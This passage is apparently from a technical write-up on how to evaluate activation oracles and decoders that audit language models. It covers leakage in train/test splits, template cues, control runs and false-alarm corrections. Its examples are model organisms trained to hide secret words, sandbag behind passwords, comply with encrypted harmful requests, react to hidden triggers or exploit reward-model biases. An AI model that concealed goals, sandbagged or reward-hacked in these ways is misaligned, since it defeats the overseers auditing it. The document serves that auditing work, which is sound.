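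Two other tests required a kind of answer that was not in the adapter's training. Shenoy and colleagues made nine models that comply with harmful requests if the requests are encrypted. With the adapter, 7% to 28% of responses mentioned the willingness to comply, but none mentioned the encryption. They also tested a model trained to exploit a reward model's biases through 52 separate behaviours. The model revealed 16 of the behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it, but with the adapter it never stated the aim behind them. Each answer in the adapter's training had described a single behaviour, not an aim that explains many. A grader who gave credit for any one of the 52 behaviours would not notice that the aim was missing.

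### How varied training affects the test

More varied training also helps activation oracles. Karvonen and colleagues started with questions about system prompts, then added classification and finally context prediction. The full mixture scored best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best score in the other two.

The full mixture also had more examples, so a comparison on Qwen3-8B used 400,000 examples in each training set. The set that included context prediction did better on most tests, even though it had fewer question-and-answer examples. More varied training data therefore helps even when the amount of data stays the same.

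Adding a training dataset can also make a held-out test more similar to the training data. Oracles trained on classification did better on the held-out classification datasets than those trained only on system prompts. Karvonen and colleagues expected this because the system-prompt data contains no classification tasks. Gains on Taboo are better evidence of a general ability, since none of the added data resembles that game.

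A newer recipe from Bauer and colleagues raised the average score on AObench, their set of tests for oracles, from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The largest step, to 0.310, came from replacing the system-prompt questions with questions about the target model's written reasoning. Several AObench tests also concern that reasoning, such as predicting whether the model is about to revise it. Some of the gain may therefore come from training and test tasks becoming more alike, though this is unlikely to explain all of it because most of the individual tests improved.

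Bauer and colleagues also suggest training oracles on activations from fine-tuned models. That may well produce better oracles, but knowledge stored in the weights would no longer be a new kind of information to these oracles, so a Taboo score would have to be interpreted differently.

### Building a task split

An evaluator can start by recording three things for every training and test task: what the question asks, what form the answer takes, and whether the information is in the prompt or the model's weights. Tasks that ask the same thing belong in one group, whatever their source, and the whole group goes in either training or test.

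The fourteen classification datasets would form about seven groups: truth, sentiment, entailment, gender, grammar, language and topic. The topic group would combine news topics, headlines and named entities. The evaluator could train seven oracles, leaving out a different group each time and testing on it. This would give scores for seven new questions, compared with two or three in the original split. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B takes about 10 hours on one H100 GPU, so all seven would take about 70 GPU-hours. The evaluator would also have to search the system-prompt questions for overlaps with the held-out group, such as questions about a persona's gender.

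Rotating which group of tasks is held out tests the decoder only on new questions about text. To test it on a new kind of information, the evaluator needs model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a secret, and must exclude every model with that kind of secret from the decoder's training.

As with concepts, researchers need a separate set of tasks for choosing settings. Bauer and colleagues used AObench scores to compare layers and injection strengths, so their final AObench score of 0.435 is probably slightly too high. For their Claude Haiku 3.5 oracle, Karvonen and colleagues chose the learning rate using familiar tasks and some new tasks that they left out of their reported results, which is better practice.

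## Separating prompt and question templates

A decoder may have seen a test's wording in training even when the secret, the target model and the task are all new to it. A template is wording that stays the same while the details change, such as "Is this article about ___?" If a template tends to go with certain answers in training, a decoder can learn the association and answer without reading the activations. Its score then depends on whether the test repeats the template.

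### How wording can reveal an answer

A target prompt can narrow down the answer without containing it. Prompts that press a Taboo model to reveal its secret usually mention a secret word, so a decoder that recovers the prompt by text inversion can infer that the answer is a word, but not which one. Prompts reveal much more if they differ between models. If an evaluator records a "moon" model on requests for hints and a "leaf" model on arithmetic questions, the decoder can name the secret just by telling the two kinds of prompt apart. Bersia and Gaintseva avoid this by giving every model the same 100 prompts of each kind.

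The decoder question can also narrow the answer. Shenoy and colleagues varied their training questions with the type of behaviour. For models that follow a crude rule of thumb, the question described the task. If the task is to choose between builders' bids, someone could sensibly guess "I always pick the lowest bid" without examining the model. Another question asked for the model's most characteristic harmful tendency, which rules out every harmless behaviour. For outside models such as those in AuditBench, they used a mixture of questions. If they still matched questions to the behaviour when testing held-out behaviours from their own categories, the questions may explain some of the gap between 64.4% on those behaviours and about 10% on AuditBench.

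Training answers have templates too. Shenoy and colleagues think this is why their adapter kept mentioning passwords when it described sandbagging models that had none. A correct reading can also be marked wrong because of its format. In Karvonen and colleagues' test on hidden instructions, the expected answer was a phrase of three to five words, but the oracle answered in full sentences, like the system-prompt data it had trained on. Karvonen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 extract the phrase before grading. Without that step, the score would partly have measured the oracle's style.

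A chat template wraps a chat model's text in marker tokens that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Qwen3's template inserts an empty reasoning block when the user turns reasoning off. Bersia and Gaintseva kept reasoning off throughout, because mixing the two settings changes the activations that reach the oracle. If an evaluator recorded secret-keeping models with reasoning off and ordinary models with it on, a decoder could tell them apart by the empty block. A fixed recording position can also act as a template. Karvonen and colleagues found that always training on the same position, such as the last token before the end marker, made their oracles generalise poorly, so they varied the position over the last few tokens.

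### Balanced answers, predictable questions

The question can predict the answer even when a dataset has equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers. In an invented example, a dataset has 1,000 short biographies, 800 of men and 200 of women. The question names the right gender for half of each group and the wrong gender for the other half.

| | "Is this about a man?" | "Is this about a woman?" |
|---|---|---|
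| 800 texts about men | 400 Yes | 400 No |
| 200 texts about women | 100 No | 100 Yes |

Each answer appears 500 times, but a decoder that always outputs "Yes" for "man" and "No" for "woman" is right 800 times, so it scores 80% without using the activations. It would also score about 80% on held-out biographies from the same source, even if every person in them were new. On a test with equal numbers of men and women, it would score 50%.

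Karvonen and colleagues built most of their yes/no questions this way. They kept the true label for a random half of the examples and used a wrong one for the rest, then checked that each task had roughly as many "Yes" answers as "No". That check would not detect the problem above. Whether their gender questions have this problem depends on how many of the source texts are about men.

A better check is to count the answers separately for each wording and for each word that fills the blank. In the example, using 200 texts about men instead of 800 would fix the imbalance. Paraphrases are safe if the builder assigns them at random. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 20 per task. These carry no information about the answer if each appears equally often with "Yes" and "No". The risk is greater when different scripts generate the positive and negative examples.

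### Identical activations before the user's message

As noted earlier, a split by prompt leaves identical vectors in training and test at positions before the user's message. This happens because, in the language models discussed here, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it:

$$h_p = f(t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_p).$$

Two recordings from the same model and layer are therefore identical whenever the text up to the recorded token is the same, even if the later text differs. Blasi Núñez and colleagues use the term "prefix positions" for the positions before the user's message, which in their set-up hold the opening markers of the chat template and the instruction "You are a helpful assistant." Twenty Taboo models and 140 user prompts would give 2,800 recordings at a prefix position but only 20 different vectors.

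Duplicate checks on the prompts would not catch this, since the 140 prompts really are different.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues divided their models by secret word, so no Taboo vector appears on both sides of their split. Repetition can still make their results look more precise than they are. Seven test models and 140 prompts give 980 test cases at each prefix position, but only seven of these are distinct. They found that the autoencoder named a model's secret at these positions for almost all prompts or for almost none. With seven validation models and two training runs, one model switching between these outcomes in one run changes the average by about 7 percentage points. An error bar that treats the 980 test cases as independent would be about twelve times too narrow, because $\sqrt{980/7} \approx 11.8$.

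The same repetition nearly spoiled their test on models fine-tuned to give harmful advice. By default, the AI agent receives the oracle's descriptions of the first few tokens of 20 prompts. Qwen2.5's chat template starts with a fixed system message, so the agent would have received 20 copies of one description. They gave the agent descriptions of whole prompts instead.

Duplicates also occur outside the chat template. In Karvonen and colleagues' test on invented people, each target prompt is "My name is" followed by a name, so the activations before the name are the same for everyone. Bersia and Gaintseva's roughly 300 recordings per model with a fixed neutral reply are 100 replies stored three times each, to match the number of recordings for other prompts. Putting a random fifth of them in a test set would leave about 96% of the test recordings with at least one exact copy in training.

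To prevent this, an evaluator can group recordings by model, layer and the exact tokens up to the recorded position, then keep each group on one side of the split. To get new test vectors at prefix positions, the evaluator has to change the prefix itself, for example by rewriting the system message, because new user messages don't change the vectors there.

### Prompts shared across a word split

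Blasi Núñez and colleagues test on new words but use the same 140 elicitation prompts as in training. The prompts come from Cywiński and colleagues' collection, which Karvonen and colleagues also used.

This overlap can't reveal which word a test model is hiding, because each prompt was paired equally often with all six words in training. It could still make the word easier to read. Part of each activation difference the autoencoder receives probably reflects how any Taboo model responds to that prompt. After training on six models' responses, the autoencoder may learn to discount this shared part, which would help with a seventh model on the same prompt but not on a new one.

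Some evidence suggests that the learning wasn't tied to exact training inputs. For Qwen, the autoencoder was trained only on positions a quarter and half of the way through the user prompt, yet recovery also improved at later user-prompt positions and at most tokens of the assistant's turn. But these positions belong to the same 140 prompts. Running the trained autoencoder on the study's 20 neutral prompts, such as a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, would directly test how much of the gain carries over to other prompts. This would be easy to do, because the study already used these prompts on the autoencoder before the extra training. It would also be a harder test, since the neutral prompts don't ask about the secret.

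Keeping some elicitation prompts for testing would have had little downside. With 100 prompts for training and 40 for testing, Qwen's Taboo training data would have shrunk from 1,680 examples to 1,200. The 40 should not be chosen at random, however, because a random split would probably put similar prompts in both sets. For example, three of ten prompts from this collection printed in the study state that the guessing game is over and then ask for the word.

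### A new trigger with the same question

Goel and colleagues' adapter did almost as well when an invisible zero-width space replaced the numerical code in the test models' trigger. The table compares its average grades for Qwen3-4B with those of a second method, in which another model guessed the topic from the test model's replies to 20 questions asked without the trigger.

| Trigger in the test models | Adapter | Guess from 20 ordinary replies |
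|---|---|---|
| Code phrase, as in training | 4.76 | 1.38 |
| Zero-width space at the start | 4.66 | 1.69 |
| Zero-width space at a random place | 4.58 | 2.31 |

The adapter evidently doesn't need the code phrase to find a topic, but the last row calls for some caution. The rise from 1.38 to 2.31 in the right-hand column means that these models revealed the hidden topic more often. That may have made the topic easier for the adapter to find and offset some of the drop in performance caused by the new trigger.

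The experiment also doesn't test whether the adapter works when the question is worded differently. The trigger is part of the test model's fine-tuning data and never appears in the question to the adapter. That question was "What topic were you trained on?" in every training example and every test, so an adapter that worked only with those exact words would get the same grades. Asking the 100 test models "Which subject do you keep bringing up?" would test this without any new training.

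### Choosing the best question

Evaluators can also leak test information through the questions they choose to report. Suppose several questions are equally good and their measured accuracies have independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. Reporting the better of two raises the expected score by $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $0.56\sigma$, and reporting the best of ten raises it by about $1.54\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 5 points, the gains are 2.8 and 7.7 points.

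Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret-keeping task, picked the better one on a separate validation set of target prompts, and reported its results. This removes any advantage from luck with the test prompts. It probably doesn't remove luck with the secrets, because new validation prompts can still involve the same secret words. A question that happens to work well for "moon" will do well on both sets of prompts. Validating on models with different secret words would prevent this.

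Someone auditing a real model has no known answers to use in choosing a question, so the average score over several reasonable questions is a better guide than the score of the best one. In their test on models trained to give harmful advice, Karvonen and colleagues used a single open-ended question and did not revise it.

### Removing cues from the target models' training data

Fine-tuning data often contains wording that reveals the hidden behaviour. A target model can learn that wording, and a decoder or adapter can then learn to detect the wording instead of the behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues took several steps to prevent this when they built their training models.

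- For models that follow a rule of thumb, they generated responses with the rule in the system prompt, then had Claude Sonnet 4 remove any explicit mention of the rule while keeping the answer and reasoning. They also reworded each problem template many times and varied its numbers.
- For models with a trigger, they added 1,000 normal responses to each dataset. Half follow a trigger that no model uses, and half follow triggers borrowed from ten other models. An odd phrase in the prompt therefore doesn't always lead to odd behaviour.
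- For sandbagging models, they included fake passwords, and also real passwords on questions outside the sandbagged category. A password alone doesn't predict whether the answer is right.
- For role-play models, they replaced the old labels "Human:" and "Assistant:" in the source data with the target model's own chat format. Those labels could have marked two whole categories of behaviour.

These steps remove cues within a category, but the categories still differ in how they were made. The rule-of-thumb datasets have 450 to 1,000 examples and no normal responses, whereas the datasets for rare quirks have 10,000 examples, and only 6% to 15% of those show the quirk. An adapter might use these differences to identify the category and then describe something typical of it. The rules of thumb also come from only 14 types of problem, such as choosing one option from several, so the 98 models average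 seven per type. Holding out a random tenth of these models would leave most problem types in both the training and test sets.

### Splitting by template family

The first step is to sort target prompts into families by what they do, not by the words they share. For Taboo models, the user might claim that the game is over in one family, claim administrator rights in another, and ask for the word letter by letter in a third. Exact repeats between datasets also need checking. One prompt, in which the user says the game is over and wants the word "for the purpose of my notes", appears in both Bersia and Gaintseva's study and the collection Blasi Núñez and colleagues used. Training on one and testing on the other would put this prompt in both the training and test sets.

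If question families are too narrow, held-out questions can still closely resemble the training questions. Goel and colleagues wrote 450 ordinary questions, one for each combination of 45 subjects and ten styles, such as academic, poetic and full of typos. They fine-tuned their models on six styles and drew the 20 questions in the table above from the other four. Using those 20 questions worked better for finding the topic than having an AI agent write its own, even though the agent could also question the original model. Goel and colleagues think the 20 questions were so similar to the fine-tuning questions that they sometimes set off the hidden behaviour by accident. Holding out subjects as well as styles would have made the two sets more different.

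Next, the evaluator holds out entire families and entire secrets together. With twenty words and four families of equal size, training on fifteen words and three families uses 45 of the 80 combinations. The main score comes from the five combinations in which both the word and the family are new. The other 30 are useful for diagnosis, because in 15 only the family is new and in 15 only the word is new.

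One held-out family may be unusually easy or hard, so it is better to train a decoder on each family and test it on all of them. This invented grid shows accuracy on new words:

| Trained on | Tested on hint requests | Tested on demands | Tested on neutral replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint requests | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Demands | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Neutral replies | 60% | 45% | 40% |

Reading along the top row, accuracy falls from 80% to an average of 40%, but most of that fall occurs because demands and neutral replies are harder for every decoder. The cost of an unfamiliar template has to be measured down a column. If $a_{ij}$ is the accuracy of a decoder trained on family $i$ and tested on family $j$, and there are $T$ families, the cost for family $j$ is

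$$a_{jj} - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i \neq j} a_{ij}.$$

This gives 15 points for hint requests, 12.5 for demands and 10 for neutral replies. Bersia and Gaintseva's transfer test for probes has the same form, and the 48 pairs in which only the prompt type changes isolate the effect of the template. An oracle that has never trained on Taboo models needs only a separate score for each family of test prompts, not a grid.

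A low score throughout a column may also come from the target model. Karvonen and colleagues' models of invented people answered over 80% of open questions correctly but only about 55% of yes/no questions about the same facts, close to chance. The evaluator should check that the target model can use its secret under each template. A model that fails this check may still contain the information, since for Llama and Qwen the oracles did better on the yes/no questions than the models themselves.

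Finally, the evaluator varies the decoder question at test time, which needs no retraining. Of 20 paraphrases, five can be held out for the test, preferably written by a different person or model, because paraphrases from a single source tend to sound alike. Yes/no and open versions should have separate scores. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter scored over 90% when asked whether a model had a particular behaviour, but that was one of the several forms of question it was trained on.

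Scores for individual wordings are worth reporting alongside the average. One of the two sandbagging models also had decoy behaviours, and Shenoy and colleagues' adapter often described those instead of the sandbagging, especially when the question was about quirks in general rather than harmful behaviour.

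## Running controls that show whether the answer came from the activations

Even when a clean split ensures that the decoder wasn't trained on the secret, target model, task or wording used in a test, its answers may not come from the activations. Suppose the target prompt mentions a New Zealand fifty-cent coin and the decoder question asks for the official currency. The decoder is a language model that learned about New Zealand in pretraining, so it only has to recover the country's name from the activations and can supply the currency from its own knowledge. It would answer correctly even if the target model had never learned what the currency was.

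To check for this, evaluators repeat the test with one ingredient removed or exchanged and compare the scores.

### What each control removes

| Control run | What changes | What a high score in the control means |
|---|---|---|
| No activation | The decoder gets only the question | The question or the decoder's habits supply the answer |
| Text only | A model reads the target prompt in writing, with no activations | The prompt is enough to answer the question |
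| Swapped activations | The decoder gets activations from a different case | Answers don't depend on the case |
| Base-model activations | The target model before fine-tuning processes the same prompt | The answer doesn't come from the fine-tuning |
| Shuffled labels | The evaluator scores each answer against another case's label | A few common answers earn much of the score |
| Unrelated prompts | The fine-tuned model processes a prompt unconnected with its secret | The secret leaves a trace even when the model doesn't need it |

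The no-activation run measures the guess rate directly but may underestimate it. During training, the decoder always had activations at its placeholders. If the evaluator skips the injection, the decoder processes a row of bare question marks instead, and it may fail only because that input is unfamiliar. It is safer to also run a version that injects an average activation from unrelated texts, and to use the higher of the two scores.

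A control also needs as many tries as the decoder gets. Li and colleagues, whose decoder couldn't read invented biographies, tested Patchscopes, an older method that inserts an activation into an ordinary model without training it. They inserted each activation at every layer in turn and counted a success if any output contained the answer. On favourite sports and board games that they had assigned to people at random, Patchscopes scored 24% and 27%. An ordinary model asked the same number of times, without activations, scored 19% on both. If the control had been given only one try, Patchscopes would have looked much better than it was.

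If every case uses the same decoder question, swapping activations and shuffling labels give the same score, because both compare each answer with another case's label. The evaluator can then shuffle the labels and rescore the existing answers without running the decoder again. If the questions differ, the evaluator has to run the decoder on the swapped activations and should score each answer against two labels. When the answers come from the activations, accuracy should fall to the guess rate against the original case's label and stay high against the label of the case that supplied the activations.

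Shuffled labels can also expose a faulty scoring procedure. Torrielli and colleagues included them, along with random scores, in their study of which tokens are worth describing. Both should give an AUROC of 0.5, and the random scores came out between 0.486 and 0.505.

Unlike a high score on the other controls, a high score on unrelated prompts doesn't mean that the decoder ignored the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva interpret it as evidence of a persistent trace of the secret, which is weaker than evidence that the model is using the secret. If a decoder names the secret on hint requests but not on unrelated prompts, it is unlikely to be producing that word regardless of the input.

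### A benchmark that text alone can solve

Li and colleagues ran the text-only control on a set of factual questions that earlier studies had used to test decoders. The target prompt mentions, for example, a country or an athlete, and the decoder must supply a related fact. They trained a decoder for Llama-3.1-8B on Pan and colleagues' data, then compared it with an ordinary copy of Llama that received the target prompt and the question as text.

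Another control tested whether text inversion could explain the decoder's success. A separate model, trained on 8.8 million passages to rebuild text from activations, reconstructed each target prompt, and an ordinary Llama then answered from the reconstruction.

| Fact | Cases | Decoder | Text only | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 128 | 79% | 82% | 82% |
| Country of a dish | 36 | 45% | 58% | 59% |
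| Position of an athlete | 1,344 | 66% | 59% | 58% |
| Sport of an athlete | 1,088 | 84% | 76% | 76% |
| Maker of a product | 864 | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| Constellation of a star | 176 | 41% | 43% | 42% |
| Average of the six | | 64% | 64% | 64% |

The decoder's average matches the text-only model's, so a score of 64% on this benchmark is no evidence that a decoder reads anything beyond the prompt. But the average gives the 36 dishes as much weight as the 1,344 athletes. Weighted by the number of cases, the decoder scores about 71% and the text-only model 66%, and the decoder's lead on both athlete tasks is statistically significant.

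The decoder's lead over the text-only model may come from the scoring. An answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, which penalises the text-only model for long replies, but the decoder had learned to answer briefly. The lead also didn't recur consistently with Ministral-8B, where the text-only model averaged 68% and the decoder 61%. An evaluator can avoid this uncertainty by instructing the text-only model to be brief, or by fine-tuning it on the same questions and answers with written prompts in place of activations.

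Two methods with the same average accuracy can succeed on different cases. If the decoder and the text-only model were each right in 64% of cases and their successes were independent, only the decoder would be right in 23% of cases ($0.64 \times 0.36$). The evaluator should count the cases that only the decoder gets right and the cases that only the text-only model gets right. McNemar's test, which Li and colleagues used, compares these two counts. Running the text-only model twice shows how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

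When the inverter had an activation for every token, its reconstructions were nearly word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original wording. From a single activation, the better of two inverters scored only 13. It turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which keeps the sentence structure but changes the stadium's name. An ordinary Llama still answered about 30% of the questions correctly from these inexact reconstructions, so giving a decoder fewer activations makes text inversion harder but doesn't rule it out.

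These results show that text inversion would be enough to get these scores, but they don't prove that decoders work that way. Zhao and colleagues found something similar on their own questions. A model trained only to reconstruct the source text scored 0.411 out of 1, compared with 0.433 and 0.516 for two decoders trained on questions. The question-trained decoders had learned which details of a text the questions would be about, which could explain their advantage without any deeper reading of the activations. Zhao and colleagues also gave a smaller reconstruction model further training that favoured more informative reconstructions. Its score rose from 0.348 to 0.409, above the 0.374 scored by a question-trained decoder of the same size.

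It helps to write questions that are hard to answer from the text alone. Bauer and colleagues had a language model split a passage of the target model's reasoning in two and write a question about the second half. The question had to be hard to answer from the first half's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. A good reader can still often predict the second half from the first, so these questions need a text-only run too.

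Another easy check is to put a wrong answer in the question. In one example, Li and colleagues used the New Zealand coin as the target prompt. When they tentatively suggested the forint in the question, the decoder output the New Zealand dollar instead. When they insisted that the currency must be the shekel, the decoder's answer matched the suggestion. Wrong suggestions generally lowered performance, so a decoder's confirmation is weak evidence if the question already contained the answer.

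### PersonaQA and its variants

Li and colleagues built a second test, PersonaQA, in which the prompt doesn't contain the answer. They invented 72 people with six attributes each, such as a country and a favourite food, and had language models write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person. They fine-tuned target models on these texts, then recorded activations on a prompt that contains only "My name is" and the person's name.

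There are three versions. In the original, the attributes suit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The shuffled version assigns the same attributes at random, so he comes from France and likes skiing. In the version with invented attributes, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

| Attribute | Text only, original | Decoder, original | Decoder, shuffled | Decoder, invented |
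|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 36% | 72% | 3% | 0% |
| Food | 13% | 19% | 3% | 0% |
| Drink | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Music | 9% | 33% | 6% | 0% |
| Sport | 22% | 29% | 8% | 0% |
| Board game | 11% | 42% | 1% | 0% |

On the original version, the decoder did twice as well as the text-only model at naming the country. The shuffled version showed that the decoder was not reading facts from the target model, but an evaluator who ran only the text-only control would have concluded that it was. The contrast was even starker with Ministral. The decoder named every country correctly on the original version, compared with 3% for the text-only model, but its accuracy fell to 1% after shuffling. The text-only model was far too weak a baseline because it often refused to answer or ran past the 20-token limit.

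Li and colleagues then rescored the decoder's answers about the Llama target trained on shuffled facts, using the original attributes as labels. Accuracy for countries rose from 3% to 94%. The decoder evidently output "Pakistan" for names like Mohammad Aziz regardless of what the target model had learned about the person.

They attribute these answers to the decoder's own knowledge. The answers could also come from the target model, which started as an ordinary Llama and probably still associates the name with Pakistan. If so, its activations would carry that association. Rescoring can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the decoder missed the fact added by fine-tuning, which is what an auditor would want to know.

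The zeros for invented attributes are harder to interpret. The target model had learned the facts fairly well, completing sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from" with 50% to 92% accuracy, depending on the attribute. But the model may not retrieve a favourite drink until the text calls for one, and "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't. The decoder would also have to produce words it had never encountered, such as "Veloria". A failure could mean that the information wasn't in the recorded activations or that the decoder couldn't put it into words.

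### A decoder that has learned the invented facts

To remove the problem of unfamiliar words, Li and colleagues taught the decoder about the invented world. They made a larger set of 200 people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute. The target model learned about all 200. They trained the decoder on written biographies of 160 of them, then on activations as usual, and tested it on the other 40.

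They also applied this decoder to an ordinary Llama that had no information about these people. A decoder that reports only information from the target model should score zero there. For comparison, they trained a linear probe on activations for the 160 people, taken from the target model that had the information, and tested it on the 40.

| Attribute | Decoder, informed target | Decoder, uninformed target | Probe, informed target |
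|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 20% | 12% | 18% |
| Food | 25% | 45% | 38% |
| Drink | 33% | 28% | 30% |
| Music | 23% | 23% | 20% |
| Sport | 15% | 26% | 25% |
| Board game | 28% | 28% | 20% |
| Average | 24% | 27% | 25% |

The decoder did no better when the target model had learned the facts than when it hadn't. The 24% score is therefore no evidence that the decoder got its answers from the activations, although it would look good compared with the zeros in the previous table.

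Li and colleagues conclude that the decoder's answers come from its own stored knowledge. It could be recovering a person's name from the activations and recalling the biography, or it could have learned the short list of possible answers and be guessing. Guessing seems more likely to explain most of the score. A random guess is right 10% of the time with ten equally common values and 20% with five. If 40% of the people share a favourite food, a decoder that always names that food scores 40%. Recall should have produced much higher scores for people the decoder had learned about. Before its training on activations, it could complete sentences about their favourite sports with 97% accuracy and their favourite foods with 93%, yet it scored only 26% and 45% when reading the uninformed model's activations. Some of this knowledge may have been lost in later training.

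The split of 160 and 40 people prevents the decoder from looking up a biography, but the same ten or fewer values appear in both sets. With only 40 test people, a score of 24% also has a standard error of about 7 points, and asking several questions about the same person doesn't reduce it much. The score from always giving the most common value among the 160 training people is missing. Without it, even the probe's 25% is hard to interpret, since a probe that had learned only which values are common might do as well.

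### Results that survive the controls

To answer this criticism, Karvonen and colleagues made their own version of PersonaQA, because the original dataset wasn't public. It has 100 people with shuffled attributes and 500 texts about each person. An untrained model that received the activations got about 5% of the answers right, and the fully trained oracles for open models got about 14%. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%.

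Many attribute values belong to only three to five of the 100 people, so always guessing one such value would be right 3% to 5% of the time. The untrained model's 5% is therefore about what guessing would produce. Correcting for this with the guess-rate formula gives an $r$ of about 9% for the open models. For Claude, $r$ would be about 32% if its guess rate is also 5%.

The scores are modest, but the activations are the only obvious source for the correct answers. The prompt contains only a name, the shuffling makes that name uninformative, and the oracles trained only on the unmodified model, so they had no chance to learn the facts. The oracles still missed most of what the target models had learned. On Claude, oracles trained on different mixtures performed about equally well, so the 35% doesn't show that more varied training helps there.

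Torrielli and colleagues' result is stronger because their experiment effectively swaps the activations while holding the text fixed. As described earlier, the decoder gave three different answers for three Taboo models, even though the text was identical. This rules out both the decoder's own knowledge and text inversion as the source of the answers, since either would give the same answer for all three models.

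Luck is an unlikely explanation, even with only three words. There are six ways to match three words to three models, so the correct matching would come out best one time in six by chance. It came out best for all four original models, which would happen by chance with probability $(1/6)^4$, or 1 in 1,296. The test also accounts for any tendency of the autoencoder to favour certain words, because each matching uses every word once.

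### Where released oracles fail

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested the published oracles for Qwen3 on three tasks where text inversion can't help. The oracles performed at or near chance on all three.

- Given activations from an arithmetic problem, recorded before the model had written any of the answer, the oracle had to predict the answer. It produced the same handful of numbers whatever the problem was.
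- The target model changed its answer to suit the user's preference, then wrote reasoning that never mentioned the user. The oracle couldn't reliably distinguish this reasoning from the ordinary kind.
- The target model worked on a puzzle that lacked a key piece of information. The oracle couldn't identify what the model was confused about.

For the puzzles, the researchers found short phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred word for word in the model's reasoning about both complete and incomplete problems. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. The autoencoders passed the same kind of comparison on Taboo models.

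The oracles did better at explaining why a reasoning model abandons a line of thought. The researchers then edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would change course for a different reason. The oracles' correct answers mostly repeated keywords near the recorded tokens, as text inversion would predict.

They also asked about topics that Chinese developers train their models to avoid, and here the oracle's answers came mostly from its own knowledge. An oracle for Qwen is a copy of Qwen, so it already has the facts that the target model withholds. It sometimes revealed more without the activations than with them. A correct answer about a censored event is therefore weak evidence of what the activations contain.

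Some of these failures may come from how the researchers ran the tests. Bauer and colleagues attribute much of the poor result on user preferences to the oracle's bias towards answering "No". However, Jakkli and colleagues had measured an AUROC of 0.60 on their test, which used only twenty prompts, so the bias may not be the whole explanation. The number of activations also matters. When Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why a model was about to change course, its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The higher score was better than that of an ordinary model given the full text.

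A low score can also mean that the target model doesn't have the information yet. If the model computes a long number digit by digit, its activations may not contain the full answer before the first digit appears. The evaluator should first show that a probe trained and tested on separate examples can recover the answer from the same activations.

It also helps to include a case the decoder should pass. Jakkli and colleagues steered the target model towards a theme by adding a direction to its activations. The oracle detected weak steering before any change appeared in the text. It also did fairly well at choosing between several plausible reasons for a change of course and at predicting neighbouring tokens. The oracles can evidently get information from activations that isn't in the text, but not for every question an auditor might ask.

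### The word-by-model table

Even when the answer isn't in the prompt, a decoder can output the right word just because it outputs that word often. Blasi Núñez and colleagues checked for this with a table that has a row for each Taboo model and a column for each secret word. Each cell gives the percentage of the model's activation differences for which at least one of four descriptions mentions the word. Cells on the diagonal show the rate of correct answers, and the rest show false alarms.

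The Qwen autoencoder often outputs "book" when that is the wrong answer (a 40% false-alarm rate), so entries appear throughout that word's column. The same happens to a lesser degree with "song". Blasi Núñez and colleagues conclude that this explains the two words' high hit rates.

Let $a_w$ be how often the decoder names word $w$ for the model that hides it, and $b_w$ how often it names $w$ for the other models. The simplest correction for the habit is to report $a_w - b_w$. The guess-rate formula, with $b_w$ as the guess rate, estimates $r_w$, the share of cases in which the decoder reads the word.

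The table below applies both corrections to two words. The 40% is the measured rate for "book", and the other rates are invented.

| Word | Own model ($a_w$) | Other models ($b_w$) | Difference | $r_w$ | Chance that a hit is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| book | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 33% | 7% |
| cloud | 20% | 1% | 19 points | 19% | 51% |

The last column takes the position of an auditor who knows that a model hides one of twenty equally likely words and sees one of them in a description. For "book", the probability that the model really hides it is

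$$\frac{0.60}{0.60 + 19 \times 0.40} \approx 0.07,$$

barely above the 5% the auditor started with. For "cloud" it rises to about 51%. Subtraction makes the two words look about equally readable, but it doesn't show how much to trust a single hit. That depends on the ratio of $a_w$ to $b_w$, which is 1.5 for "book" and 20 for "cloud".

The evaluator should correct each word's score before averaging. In this example, the raw average is 40% and the corrected one is 26%. The score and the rate subtracted from it should also be based on the same number of tries. If four descriptions were independent and had a 40% chance that at least one mentioned "book", each would have only a 12% chance, so subtracting 40% from a single-try score would overcorrect.

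An average over the other models can hide confusion between particular pairs. On Gemma-3-12B, before the extra training, the autoencoder confused "flag" with "blue" 6.1% of the time. A stricter correction subtracts the highest false-alarm rate in the column instead of the average. Training can also change the rates, so the evaluator needs a new table for every version of the decoder. Before the extra training, the Qwen autoencoder mentioned "leaf" about 5% of the time for every test model. The extra training removed this tendency but introduced the one for "snow".

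The comparison models must lack the property being tested. Other Taboo models work well for testing secret words, because they were fine-tuned the same way but have a different word. They can't provide a false-alarm rate for descriptions that mention hints or concealment, since every Taboo model conceals something. Blasi Núñez and colleagues had no comparison models without concealment for their list of concealment terms, and they advise caution with those results. Models fine-tuned for an unrelated purpose, such as those that give risky financial advice, could provide that rate.

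## Measuring the drop and reporting it

An evaluator with a loose split and a strict one may be tempted to subtract one score from the other and call the difference leakage. But the two splits usually have different test cases, and those in the strict split may simply be harder:

$$\text{drop} = \text{effect of overlap} + \text{difference in difficulty}.$$

Harder test models can lower a score a lot even when the kind of split stays the same. Shenoy and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B adapters on new behaviours from their training categories. An adapter trained on five categories scored 77.3%, and one trained on seven scored 64.4%. Models in one of the two extra categories rarely show their quirk, and models in the other often have distracting quirks alongside their harmful behaviour. If each adapter was tested on the categories it was trained on, harder test models probably explain most of the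 13-point fall.

### Two decoders, one set of test cases

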